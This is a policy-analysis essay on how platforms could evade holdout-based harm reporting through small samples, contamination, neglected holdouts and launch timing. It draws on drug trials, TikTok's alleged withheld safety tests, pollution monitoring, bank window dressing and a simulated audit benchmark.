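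Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms can try out study designs in private. A firm could put 20 survey questions to small samples, find the one on which its users' answers barely move, register that question, and then follow its plan exactly. Even perfectly enforced pre-registration prevents a firm only from picking the most favorable result after the study, not from picking the most favorable question beforehand, unless someone else writes the questions.

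### A core set of measures

Chapman and Steinberg propose that regulators, researchers and platforms agree on a core set of measures for problematic use, meaning use that disrupts sleep, school or other parts of life. The set would combine users' own reports with logged behaviour, and platforms would build it into their regular A/B tests. For YouTube, they suggest reporting the distribution of daily viewing time by age as well as the average, along with late-night use and unusually long sessions.

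If a firm must report when any of the five measures in a core set falls, it gains nothing from having one good result. Each added measure makes a report more likely, but it also adds false alarms. If nothing had really changed, at least one of five independent measures would cross the 1-point threshold about 12% of the time with 980 answers per group, but only a negligible 0.016% of the time with 20,000. A long list of measures is therefore only workable with large surveys.

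The law would have to specify the wording, timing and response scale of each question as well as its topic. Users may answer differently if the survey appears after a funny video instead of after an hour of scrolling, and changing from a five-point scale to a ten-point one can make the results hard to compare with earlier years. Fixed wording also creates a First Amendment risk, because courts may see the measure as the state's opinion. A common list of questions would also suit some products better than others. A question about regret over lost time makes sense for a video feed but wouldn't detect the problem with a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says. Regulators would need to revise the list regularly, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they should also collect the doubts of a firm's own testers.

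### Subgroups that the regulator names

If the regulator names the subgroups, a firm can't hide a harmed minority in the average. In the example of the teenagers who lose 5 points, a survey with 20,000 answers per group contains about 2,000 from teenagers. The standard error for teenagers alone is about 0.8 points, so a separate test would detect the drop almost every time.

But a regulator that tests many subgroups can find apparent harm by chance. If it splits the same survey into 20 groups of 1,000 and nothing has changed for any of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop. The standard correction for 20 tests would bring this below 5%, but a subgroup would then have to lose about 3.4 points to trigger the rule. The regulator would do better to name a few groups with a known reason for concern, such as minors, and to fix the statistical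 test before the data arrive.

The subgroups must also be defined using facts from before the holdout began. Regulators would naturally want to examine heavy users, for example. Suppose that 10% of the holdout group are heavy users, with an average satisfaction of 60. In the production group, the new feed turns another 10% of users, who average 75, into heavy users. Average satisfaction among production's heavy users is then 67.5, an apparent gain of 7.5 points even if nobody's satisfaction has changed. If the regulator defines heavy users by how much they used the app before the holdout began, it compares the same kinds of people in both groups.

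### Rules against dropping a measure

Running the old measure alongside the new one would work for outcomes as it does for proxy metrics, and would stop a firm from dropping a survey question when the answers turn bad. It would burden users more than it does with proxy metrics, though, because each survey question takes up their time. The law could require firms to register studies like Project Mercury at the start and publish the result or the reason for stopping.

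Thorburn and colleagues warn that compelled disclosure in general could discourage firms from studying harm at all, and a broad version of this rule could have the same effect. Company lawyers may already be advising against some research. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on child safety, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on topics such as children's use of virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy.

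The core set avoids this problem because the firm has to collect it whether or not it wants the results. For other research, a legislature could require disclosure when a firm publicizes a finding. A platform that cites a study showing that its product improves well-being would have to list every other study it had begun on the same question, including the ones it stopped. This rule would keep firms from citing only their favorable studies while still letting them investigate suspected harms privately.

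## Whether the holdout can be kept long, large and clean

Even a well-chosen survey question can reveal harm only if the firm asks it of two groups that have used different versions of the product. The firm runs both groups, so it can survey too few holdout users, survey them too early, or let production changes reach them. It can also maintain the holdout's version so badly that almost any new product looks better. The evidence that these problems matter comes from arithmetic, two drug trials, platforms' own experiments and 2026 allegations against TikTok.

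### Too few answers

On the invented platform, 20,000 people in each group answer the satisfaction survey. Suppose the firm keeps the 20,000 production answers but collects only 500 from the holdout. The standard error becomes

25 × √(1/500 + 1/20,000) = 1.13 points.

The confidence interval now excludes zero only if the measured drop is at least 2.2 points. Since the true drop is 1.5 points, the rule fires about 26% of the time. The firm could truthfully say it surveyed more than 20,000 users. But the smaller group limits precision, and even an unlimited number of production answers would only bring the standard error down to 1.12.

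A firm may have honest reasons for keeping the holdout small, because old code is expensive to maintain and holdout users miss every improvement. A law would therefore have to set a minimum size. The usual way is to require a minimum statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. To catch a 1.5-point drop 90% of the time, the invented platform needs about 5,200 answers from the holdout. If 2% of people respond, it has to invite 260,000 holdout users to answer.

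The firm could get around a rule that specified only the number of answers. Suppose it replaces its 100-point scale with a yes-or-no question, scored 0 or 100, to which about 70% of users give the favourable answer. The standard deviation of individual scores rises from 25 points to about 46. With the same 5,200 answers and the same 1.5-point drop, the chance of a report falls from 90% to about 56%. The regulator should check statistical power using the answers the firm actually received.

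The regulator also has to choose the size of the drop the test must detect. If the firm could choose, it might design its survey to catch a 3-point drop, which takes only about 760 holdout answers. A survey that small would detect the real 1.5-point drop about 37% of the time.

### Reading the result too early

If the harm builds evenly over 12 months, the chance of a report depends heavily on when the firm takes its reading.

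| Month of the reading | True drop so far | Chance that the rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 points | under 1% |
| 6 | 0.75 points | 16% |
| 9 | 1.125 points | 69% |
| 12 | 1.5 points | 98% |

Requiring the holdout to last a year does not settle this, because the firm could run it for a year and publish the result for month six. Something similar happened with CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Its sponsor hoped to show that celecoxib caused fewer serious ulcers than two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac. Silverstein and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 2000, reporting ulcer complications at yearly rates of 0.76% on celecoxib and 1.45% on the older drugs. That difference could have been chance (p = 0.09), but a broader measure that also counted ulcers with symptoms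 favoured celecoxib more clearly (p = 0.02).

The article covered only the first six months of treatment, although the trial continued for longer. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002 that almost all the ulcer complications in the second half had occurred in patients taking celecoxib. Over the whole trial, celecoxib's advantage on these complications largely disappeared.

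The investigators defended the six-month cut-off by saying that too many patients had dropped out by then. Only 57% had received treatment for six months, and patients with stomach trouble were leaving the diclofenac group, which could have made diclofenac look safer in the later data than it was. This is a real statistical problem, but readers could not judge how serious it was because the article left out those data. A platform could make the same argument if unhappy users began to quit in month seven. It should have to publish every quarterly reading, with the number of people remaining in each group, so that others can decide which readings to trust.

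The VIGOR trial compared another painkiller, rofecoxib, with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. It counted stomach and bowel events, the measure of rofecoxib's benefit, for about a month longer than it counted heart attacks and other cardiovascular harms. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article from 2000 was based on 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks between the two cut-off dates.

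In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, saying that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. The authors replied that the events fell after a preset cut-off date and did not change the article's conclusions. The editors answered that the unequal cut-off dates had inevitably skewed the results and that nobody had told them about this feature of the design. Even without the three cases, the article showed about four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib, so the omission did not hide the danger entirely. The manufacturer had withdrawn the drug in 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk.

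The choice of closing dates affects a divergence trigger more when the true effect is close to the threshold. If the invented platform counted time spent for 12 months but closed its satisfaction survey after eight, the true drop in satisfaction would be exactly at the 1-point threshold, and the rule would fire half the time. The law should set one closing date for both measures.

Another drawback is that the firm and the regulator must wait a year for a result. Google's advertising researchers also had to wait, sometimes for months, because they measured lasting changes in behaviour only after a treatment had ended. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes their solution, a second experiment that reassigns its participants at random every day. These participants have little chance to get used to the change, so comparing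 the two experiments gives an early estimate of the slow effect. A platform could use this method to warn a regulator that harm was building, but not to replace the 12-month measurement.

### How production changes reach the holdout

Contamination makes the two groups more alike. If 40% of the effect leaks into the holdout, the measured drop shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, and the rule fires about a third of the time. A bigger survey makes this worse, because with unlimited data the firm would measure the 0.9-point drop exactly and the rule would never fire.

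One route of contamination is the social network itself, because holdout users read posts by people whose feeds have changed. *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership, What's Next* (Edelson, 2023) describes a Facebook experiment in which users with the algorithmic feed saw less political content than users with a chronological one, yet were more likely to post about politics. Some of those posts would have reached people in the other group.

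Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. Researchers at Facebook tested a change to the site's job listings that moved jobs with few applicants higher up. When they assigned individual users to the two versions at random, applications to jobs with no previous applicants rose by 71.8%. When they assigned whole commuting areas, the rise was 49.7%. The results probably differed because people in one area compete for the same jobs. When a user with the new ranking applied for a job that had no applicants, the comparison group had one fewer such job to find.

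Users of a social feed also compete with each other for attention. If the new ranking favours the kind of posts that production users have learned to write, holdout users will get fewer replies and may become less satisfied. That would shrink the gap between the groups and make the firm less likely to have to report.

The Facebook researchers' remedy is cluster randomisation, in which the platform assigns whole groups of connected users to the same version. Facebook has built this into its ordinary testing system and has formed clusters from both the social network and geography. Using many small clusters gives precise results but lets more of the effect spread between clusters. A single cluster containing everybody would capture all the influence between users but leave no comparison group.

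Suppose clustering reduces the leakage on the invented platform from 40% to 10%, so the measurable drop is 1.35 points. People in a cluster tend to be alike, so their answers provide less information than those of strangers. If each cluster contains 50 survey respondents and 1% of the variation in satisfaction lies between clusters, the standard error rises to about 0.31 points. The rule then fires 87% of the time, compared with 34% before clustering. With 500 respondents per cluster, the standard error is 0.61 points and the rule fires only 60% of the time. Facebook recovers some of the lost precision by adjusting for how users behaved before the test, which can narrow the confidence interval by over 30% in its experiments on commuting areas. But over a year, people move and make new friends, so leakage gradually increases.

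The ranking models can also contaminate the holdout. A platform may freeze the holdout's ranking formula but keep feeding it predictions from a model trained on everyone's behaviour. If production users start replying to angry posts, the model will predict more replies to angry posts for holdout users as well. The firm could train a separate model on the holdout's data alone, but a holdout of 1% of users supplies 1% of the data, which may make the feed worse. To estimate this effect, an auditor could ask the firm to train a copy of the current production model on an equally small sample and measure how much worse its predictions become.

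The same person can also end up in both groups, because the firm assigns accounts, devices or cookies (small files a website uses to recognise a browser) and one person may have several. Microsoft tells its teams to use cookies only for short experiments, because a user who clears them can be assigned to the other group on the next visit.

If each account contributes equally, someone with *n* accounts, all in production, loses 1.5 points in total, or 1.5/*n* per account. When the firm compares a production account with a holdout account, the owners' other accounts are the same on average, so the measured drop is only 1.5/*n* points. With two accounts per person, the drop is 0.75 points and the rule fires 16% of the time. With three, it is 0.5 points and the rule fires about 2% of the time.

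*People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) derived this result and estimated its size by combining data on Facebook users' cookies with the results of advertising experiments. Tests that assigned treatment by cookie understated the effect on people by a factor of about three, and needed two to three times as many people to reach the same statistical power. Logged-in accounts are much more stable than cookies, so a holdout on a social platform should have less of this problem. It will still miss the second accounts that some people keep, unless the platform links them, which raises privacy concerns.

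Dropout can distort the comparison even if nothing leaks. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) that the people who remain in a long test may differ from those who started it, and that apparent trends over time may not be real. For example, unhappy production users may quit. Enthusiasts may also leave the holdout, for instance by opening a new account to get a feature that their friends have. If 2% of holdout users leave this way, and they would have scored 95 out of 100, the holdout's average falls from 72.7 to about 72.2, and the chance of a report falls from 98% to about 57%.

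An auditor could detect some of these problems from assignment logs that recorded who was in each group on the first day, which changes reached each account and when. Facebook's testing system assigns users by a fixed calculation on their identifiers and the experiment's name, so an auditor could repeat the calculation to check that the firm hadn't moved anyone. The firm could still try many names and pick the one that produced the most dissatisfied holdout, unless the regulator supplied the name. The auditor could also use the logs to find missing respondents and duplicate accounts that the platform knows about, but not to tell whether a holdout user had become angrier because a friend in production had.

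### A neglected holdout

A firm that retrains the holdout's ranking models on time can still neglect the group in other ways that make production look better. The holdout's spam filters may miss new kinds of spam, and its old version of the app may crash more often on new phones.

Neglect can also affect the proxy metric. Dmitriev and colleagues note that when a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted. Holdout users with a badly maintained feed might similarly scroll for longer. If their daily time rises by 2.5%, from 60 minutes to 61.5, production's 62.4 minutes is only about 1.5% higher. This is below the 2% threshold, so the firm owes no report however dissatisfied production users are.

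The law would have to distinguish the product, which the firm must freeze, from its upkeep, which the firm must continue. An auditor could compare retraining dates, crash rates and loading times in the two groups, and check whether the holdout's models still predict its users' behaviour as well as they did at the start. Some decline is unavoidable because an old design may not suit new kinds of posts, so the regulator would need to say in advance how much is acceptable.

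Overlapping cohorts would help. The firm could start a new holdout every six months and keep each one for two years. A newly frozen group has the same product as everyone else, so its satisfaction should match the production group's for the first few weeks. If it immediately falls behind, the most likely explanation is poor upkeep. Comparisons with the older groups also allow more time for harm to accumulate. If production satisfaction continued to fall by 1.5 points a year, comparison with the oldest group would show a drop of 3 points. Even with 40% leakage, the measured drop would be 1.8 points, and the rule would fire more than 99% of the time.

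The drawback is that the firm has to run four frozen versions at once, each with its own models, and every additional version is easier to neglect. Two cohorts may be a better compromise, since they would still reduce the amount of harm that yearly resets hide.

### Facebook's 2020 election experiment

A firm can also disturb a comparison by changing the other group. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test how Facebook's feed algorithm affected people's political attitudes during the 2020 US election campaign. They randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting users to either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months. The chronological group spent much less time on Facebook, and the share of content it saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Surveys found no significant difference between the groups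 in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

Meta changed the algorithmic feed, which served as the comparison, during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the company had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. They found that views of misinformation in the algorithmic feed fell by at least 24%. The study had therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less misinformation than usual. Readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

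Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They agreed that the results might have differed under another version of the algorithm, and said that their article had already acknowledged this. Random assignment made the comparison valid for those three months, but it could not show how the feed performs in a normal month. Bagchi's criticism applies more to the findings on misinformation than to those on attitudes, since nobody knows whether three months of the normal algorithm would have changed attitudes either.

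A divergence trigger is meant to measure whatever the production group receives, so temporary changes should count. But a year's average that included two months of emergency changes would be a poor guide to the next year. The firm should therefore have to list, with dates, any change it shipped and then reversed during the window, since outsiders are unlikely to be able to compile that list themselves.

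A study's results may also depend on whether it gives users an algorithm or takes one away. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The earlier Meta study took an algorithm away from people who were used to it and found no such effect. The two platforms differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the direction of the switch matters. If it does, that favours frozen holdouts, because they don't take away anything users already have.

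### Withholding protection: the TikTok tests

Users in a holdout may also go without changes they badly need. In late 2021 TikTok developed a change to its algorithm that interrupted long runs of videos about depression, self-harm or suicide. In claims unsealed in October 2026, as part of a lawsuit against TikTok, New York's attorney general alleges that from early 2022 the company withheld this protection from about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, to find out whether the change reduced engagement, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*.

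One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide less than four weeks after TikTok assigned him to the group. An internal TikTok review later found that nearly 10% of the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks broke the company's rules, and that his account had gone without the protection "by design". As Biometric Update notes, this does not establish that TikTok caused his death. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the review, which described the test as a balance between safety and "the ability to measure impact on DAU" (daily active users).

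New York also describes three 2023 tests of Algo Refresh, a tool TikTok promotes as a way to reset recommendations. In more than 63,000 cases, the company allegedly gave people who tried to use the tool a version that did nothing. It compared their time on the app and the ad revenue they generated with those of users who had the working version. A product manager had objected beforehand that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that", according to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*.

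TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations. It says the complaint mischaracterises Algo Refresh and that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*, by Carville and Mekelburg, quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience". TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

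A placebo can be scientifically justified because it separates the effect of a tool from the effect of believing in it. Meta said its own study of people who gave up Facebook had failed to do this. But the users in TikTok's tests had tried to change what they were seeing, and nobody told them it hadn't worked. The measures described in the complaint were also commercial, so the tests could have shown what the tool cost TikTok without showing whether it helped anyone.

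Even people who accept A/B testing criticised how TikTok did it. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that the group without the protection was too large, and that the company should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok's internal review recommended that such groups contain less than 1% of users and that tests last seven days, but this one had lasted up to a year. A 1% group would still have left at least 1.8 million Americans without the protection.

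The invented platform could meet the 90% power requirement for a satisfaction trigger with a holdout of 260,000 people, far fewer than 15 million. But the holdout would have to last much longer than seven days, because satisfaction on that platform would fall by only about 0.03 points in a week, which no realistic survey could detect. A regulator therefore can't solve the ethical problem by shortening the whole holdout, and has to treat safety changes separately.

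### Why the safety exemption is needed and how a firm could exploit it

New York accuses TikTok of withholding a new suicide-prevention measure from some users. Without an exemption, a law that froze the holdout's product for a year would require every platform to do the same to hundreds of thousands of people, including teenagers if the holdout matched the user base.

But a firm can legally contaminate the holdout by labeling an ordinary change as a safety measure. If a notification redesign presented as protection against harassment accounts for 0.6 points of the 1.5-point drop, and both groups receive it, the comparison shows a drop of only 0.9 points.

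A firm can also gain by not using the exemption. Moehring and colleagues say that a platform "may" give the holdout a safety change, which leaves the choice to the platform. Suppose a safety change raises satisfaction by 0.5 points, while the year's other changes lower it by 1.5 points. If only production users receive the safety change, the measured drop is 1 point and the rule fires half the time. If both groups receive it, the full 1.5-point drop remains visible. A firm that wanted to avoid a report would therefore withhold its best safety features from the holdout and give it the harmful redesigns. To remove this incentive, the law should require the firm to give the holdout any change that qualifies.

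Deciding which changes qualify is harder, because a qualifying change must not increase engagement or revenue, the effect that TikTok's experiment measured. To prove that a change has no such effect, a firm would normally withhold it from some users and compare them with the rest, but the exemption is supposed to make that kind of test unnecessary.

For changes aimed at grave dangers such as suicide, it would be better to drop the engagement condition and judge the changes by their purpose and the evidence that they work. For changes aimed at milder harms, such as a new filter for rude comments, a short test on adults could be acceptable. Time spent is easy to measure precisely. If users average 60 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 60, a test with 320,000 people in each group would detect a 0.5% change at two standard errors. Ten exempted changes that each raised time spent by 0.1%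 could still go unnoticed if tested separately, so the auditor should also examine their combined effect.

A register of exemptions would make such checks possible. Before giving the holdout a safety change, the firm would record the harm the change was meant to prevent, the evidence for it, everything else in the same release and who approved it. The auditor could then ask why stopping harassment required redesigning the whole notification screen, or require the firm to split the release in two. The firm would also have to register every safety feature it withheld from any group, with the number of minors affected, because a register of exemptions alone would reveal misuse of the exemption but not a test like TikTok's.

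In a letter of 19 August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok to identify every US experiment since January 2019 in which it had withheld, disabled, delayed or reduced a protection for a control group (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that testing whether a feature works is common practice, but objected that TikTok seemed preoccupied with engagement and included minors. According to the Slovenian news report *Razkrili dokumente*, TikTok did not give them the internal review they had also requested, citing ongoing litigation. A regulator is more likely to get a complete record if the firm must report each test before it begins, when the firm doesn't yet know the result and nobody has sued over the test.

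## Whether launches can be timed around the measurement

Every holdout has a date when the product freezes and a date when the firm takes its last reading. The firm usually knows both in advance, so it can choose what to launch before and after each date. No platform has yet faced a reporting trigger of this kind, but polluters, banks and carmakers have all faced rules that depended on measurements at known times, and researchers have estimated how much they adjusted their behaviour. One simulation also models firms that know when an auditor will look.

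### Four ways to use the calendar

The simplest move is to ship a harmful change just before the freeze. Suppose a single redesign causes the invented platform's whole 1.5-point fall in satisfaction. If the firm ships it the day after the freeze, only production users receive it, and the rule fires about 98% of the time. If the firm ships it the day before, the holdout's frozen product includes it too, so both groups become equally dissatisfied and the rule fires only about three times in 100,000. An auditor who checked the holdout's size, upkeep and assignment logs would find nothing wrong.

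A firm can also avoid a report by spreading the harm over several yearly holdouts, because each reset removes earlier losses from the comparison. If satisfaction falls by only 0.5 points a year, the firm is unlikely to have to report in any year.

| End of year | Total fall in satisfaction | Chance that a new yearly holdout triggers a report | Chance that a holdout kept since the start does |
|---|---|---|---|
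| 1 | 0.5 points | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 2% | 98% |

Over the three years, the yearly holdouts have about a 7% chance of producing at least one report. An honest company that makes its product slightly worse each year gets the same result without planning it.

If the firm surveys users only in the last two weeks of the year, it can pause or soften the changes users dislike during that time. If this restores half of the lost satisfaction, the measured drop is 0.75 points and the rule fires 16% of the time. Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election show that a large platform can alter its feed for a short period, though they had a different purpose. This tactic works less well if satisfaction recovers slowly, or if the survey asks about the past three months instead of today.

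The last move is to make the baseline look worse so that later results look better. A week before the freeze, the platform could add an intrusive prompt that lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.6 points. After the freeze, it would remove the prompt for production users but leave it in place for the holdout all year. The measured drop in satisfaction would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.9, and the rule would fire about a third of the time. A burst of extra notifications could do the same for the proxy metric by raising the time holdout users spend in the app.

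A firm that delays a profitable launch loses revenue, and one that rushes a launch out before a deadline risks bugs. A platform that makes hundreds of changes a year could hardly time them all around the measurement, so it would probably time only a few large ones.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence on softening comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 and found that the air near 1,193 such sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days than on monitored ones.

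Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the only plausible explanation, and Zou's other comparisons support it. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was over 7% in counties where the previous month's particle level had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no gap where the level had been far below it. Somebody seems to have cut pollution briefly on monitored days and then let it return to normal, without raising it on other days. Local governments probably played a part, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to start a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

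A platform would have even better information than these counties. It could check its satisfaction scores every day and soften the feed only in years when the drop was approaching 1 point. But its motive might be weaker, since a county that fails the air standard faces expensive restrictions on its factories and can lose highway funding.

More frequent measurement appears to narrow the gap. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, though he saw signs of gaming at some of these sites. Daily monitoring of particles is expensive because staff have to collect and analyse filters. The EPA put the annual cost per site at about $41,000 for daily monitoring and $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. A platform, however, can spread its survey invitations over the whole year at little extra cost.

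A monitor can also stop recording at a convenient time. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with similar suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The equivalent on a platform would be a survey that breaks down in the weeks after a bad launch. The law could remove the advantage by treating any missing week as equal to the worst week of the year.

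### Banks at the end of the year

The largest banks have to hold extra capital if their failure would threaten the world's financial system. Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators and sort the banks into bands by score. Moving up a band raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5% and 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Under the original rules, ten of the 13 indicators measured the bank's position on the last day of its financial year, so a bank could lower its score by shrinking for a few days, which regulators call window dressing.

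Business also slows in late December for ordinary reasons, which makes window dressing hard to prove. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) deals with this by comparing banks close to the edge of a band, where a small cut could save a lot of capital, with banks further away. It uses quarterly data on 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved much alike until the rules took effect in 2016, after which banks near an edge cut their year-end derivatives significantly more.

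The three economists attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end fall in the contracts' face value to the scoring rules. This was about half of the total fall and about 5% of the global market. Their later brief, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, gives 3% to 5%. Derivatives count for less than 7% of a bank's score, so even a small incentive produced a large response. Naylor and colleagues also cite an estimate that year-end shrinking lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them escaped the designation.

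Another banking rule, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, provides a test of averaging. Banks in the EU could calculate this ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter. Some other jurisdictions made banks average their daily positions, so they gained less from cutting back on the last day. Research cited by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from the repo market, where banks lend and borrow against securities, significantly more at quarter-end than banks elsewhere.

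The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also proposed averages for the scoring rules in *Global systemically important banks* (2024). It preferred averages of daily values, which it said would remove any incentive for window dressing. But it saw a risk in exempting indicators that are hard to value daily, because banks might then concentrate their window dressing on those. A divergence trigger could easily have this flaw. Platforms log time spent every day, so if they surveyed satisfaction only once a year, satisfaction would be the obvious number to manipulate.

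Three finance industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that there was no substantive evidence of window dressing and that daily or monthly averages would be a significant operational burden. They suggested using the values at the end of each quarter. This would be less burdensome, but banks would still know the four dates in advance. One study cited by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks' repo volumes already fall by about 12.5% in the few days before a quarter ends.

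The Basel Committee (2026) published its final measures against window dressing on 16 October. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has proposed using average values for indicators that it now measures on a single date each year. On 1 December it was preparing to finalise its capital surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The first version of the scoring method was published in 2013, and regulators took about a decade to propose a remedy for window dressing, even though the method's reporting date had made the problem predictable.

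### Carmakers and the starting point

European carmakers provide the clearest example of an inflated baseline. In 2018 the EU was preparing to require percentage cuts in the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 2025 and 2030, relative to their 2021 level. It was also introducing a new laboratory test, in which manufacturers measured each model's emissions and then declared an official figure that could be higher than the measurement.

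That July the European Commission warned that manufacturers appeared to be inflating the declared figures. In early data from the new test, the declared figures averaged 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and were up to 13% higher for some vehicles. The Commission had also seen tests in which the car started with a depleted battery or had its stop-start function switched off, either of which makes the engine burn more fuel.

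Suppose a manufacturer's cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre, and it has to cut emissions by 15%, to 85 grams. If it declares 104.5 grams at the start and reports accurately later, it needs to reach only 88.8 grams. Overstating the baseline by 4.5% removes about a quarter of the required cut.

The suspicious pattern the Commission found in a small set of early tests did not prove intent. Manufacturers also have an honest reason to declare slightly more than they measure, because cars produced later must not exceed the declared figure. Legislators didn't need to settle the motive, because the regulation the EU adopted in 2019 calculates the starting point from measured emissions, so declaring a higher figure no longer raises it.

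This remedy would not be enough for a platform that inflated its baseline with an intrusive prompt, because the holdout's satisfaction really would be lower and any accurate survey would show that. The stop-start example is a closer comparison, because the manufacturer changed the thing it was measuring.

### A simulated firm and auditor

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, by Burnat and Davidson (2026), is the most direct test of how known audit dates affect a regulated firm's reporting. The benchmark is entirely synthetic and uses no platform data, and Burnat and Davidson chose many of its numbers so that each kind of gaming could work.

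A simulated firm reports a figure between 0% and 100% in each of 12 rounds, which could represent six years of half-yearly reports. The true figure drifts randomly from round to round. The auditor commits to a plan for when to check, and the firm then commits to a way of reporting. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the exact true figure and compares it with the report.

Some difference could come from sampling error, so the auditor allows for it. If the firm reports a share *p* based on a sample of *n* people, the auditor flags the report when the gap between the reported and true figures is greater than

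1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the firm reports 50%, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 points with a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 points with a sample of 100.

Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways to game the reports. The table gives the results when the auditor checks every third round and the firm knows the dates. The benchmark counts rounds from zero and records a run with no detection as 12.

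| Strategy | What the firm reports | Average round of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The true figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Drift | The true figure plus 5 points | 2.0 |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five noisy estimates | 2.7 |
| Attrition | The true figure plus 5 points, from a sample cut from 1,000 to 100, whenever the true figure is below 40% | Never |
| Off-audit drift | The true figure in rounds with an audit, 5 points more in all others | Never |

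The last two strategies match the two ways of escaping the rule. A firm can put its false figures in rounds that nobody checks, which Burnat and Davidson call coverage failure. Or it can base its report on so few people that the auditor has to tolerate a large gap, which they call granularity failure. A gap of 5 points is too large for a sample of 1,000 but well within the allowance for a sample of 100. Checking every round would stop the first method but not the second.

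They also tried four other audit plans. The first moved the four checks to random rounds but still told the firm the dates, and drift confined to unaudited rounds again escaped every time. The second made two scheduled checks and audited every later round after finding a gap of more than 4 points. A firm that was honest in the two scheduled rounds never triggered the extra audits. A firm that cut its sample did trigger them, but the gap was still within the allowance, so the plan never flagged a report. The third set a minimum sample of 500, which caught that firm at the first audit but would also penalise an honest firm with few users. The fourth, a single audit, caught constant drift in round 5.

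Keeping the random dates secret changed the result. A firm that added 5 points in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guessed the schedule and reported honestly on the guessed dates was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds.

These simulated firms were greedy, however. With four secret audits in 12 rounds, a firm that lies in only one round has a one-in-three chance of detection, rising to 58% for two rounds and 75% for three. Burnat and Davidson did not give their firms any profits or penalties, so the benchmark can't predict how often a real firm would take the risk.

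Repeated checks also create false alarms. When an honest firm's reports contained sampling noise, four audits flagged it at least once in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs. A stricter test reduced that rate to 6.5% or less, but under the regular schedule it took 4.2 rounds to detect cherry-picking instead of 2.7.

Under a divergence trigger, a real auditor would have only another survey with its own error, whereas the simulated auditor knows the truth. A platform that times its launches can also report accurately throughout, unlike the simulated firm, which files false figures. Surprise audits of the platform's reports would therefore find nothing, so somebody would have to measure its users at times it can't predict.

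### Secret dates or continuous surveys

Even if a regulator picked survey weeks at random and kept them secret, the platform's own staff would normally send out the survey, so they would know when it began and could make the feed more pleasant the same day. The regulator could avoid this by having the platform survey a few users every week, then randomly drawing the weeks that count after the year is over. To be safe, the platform would have to keep the feed pleasant all year.

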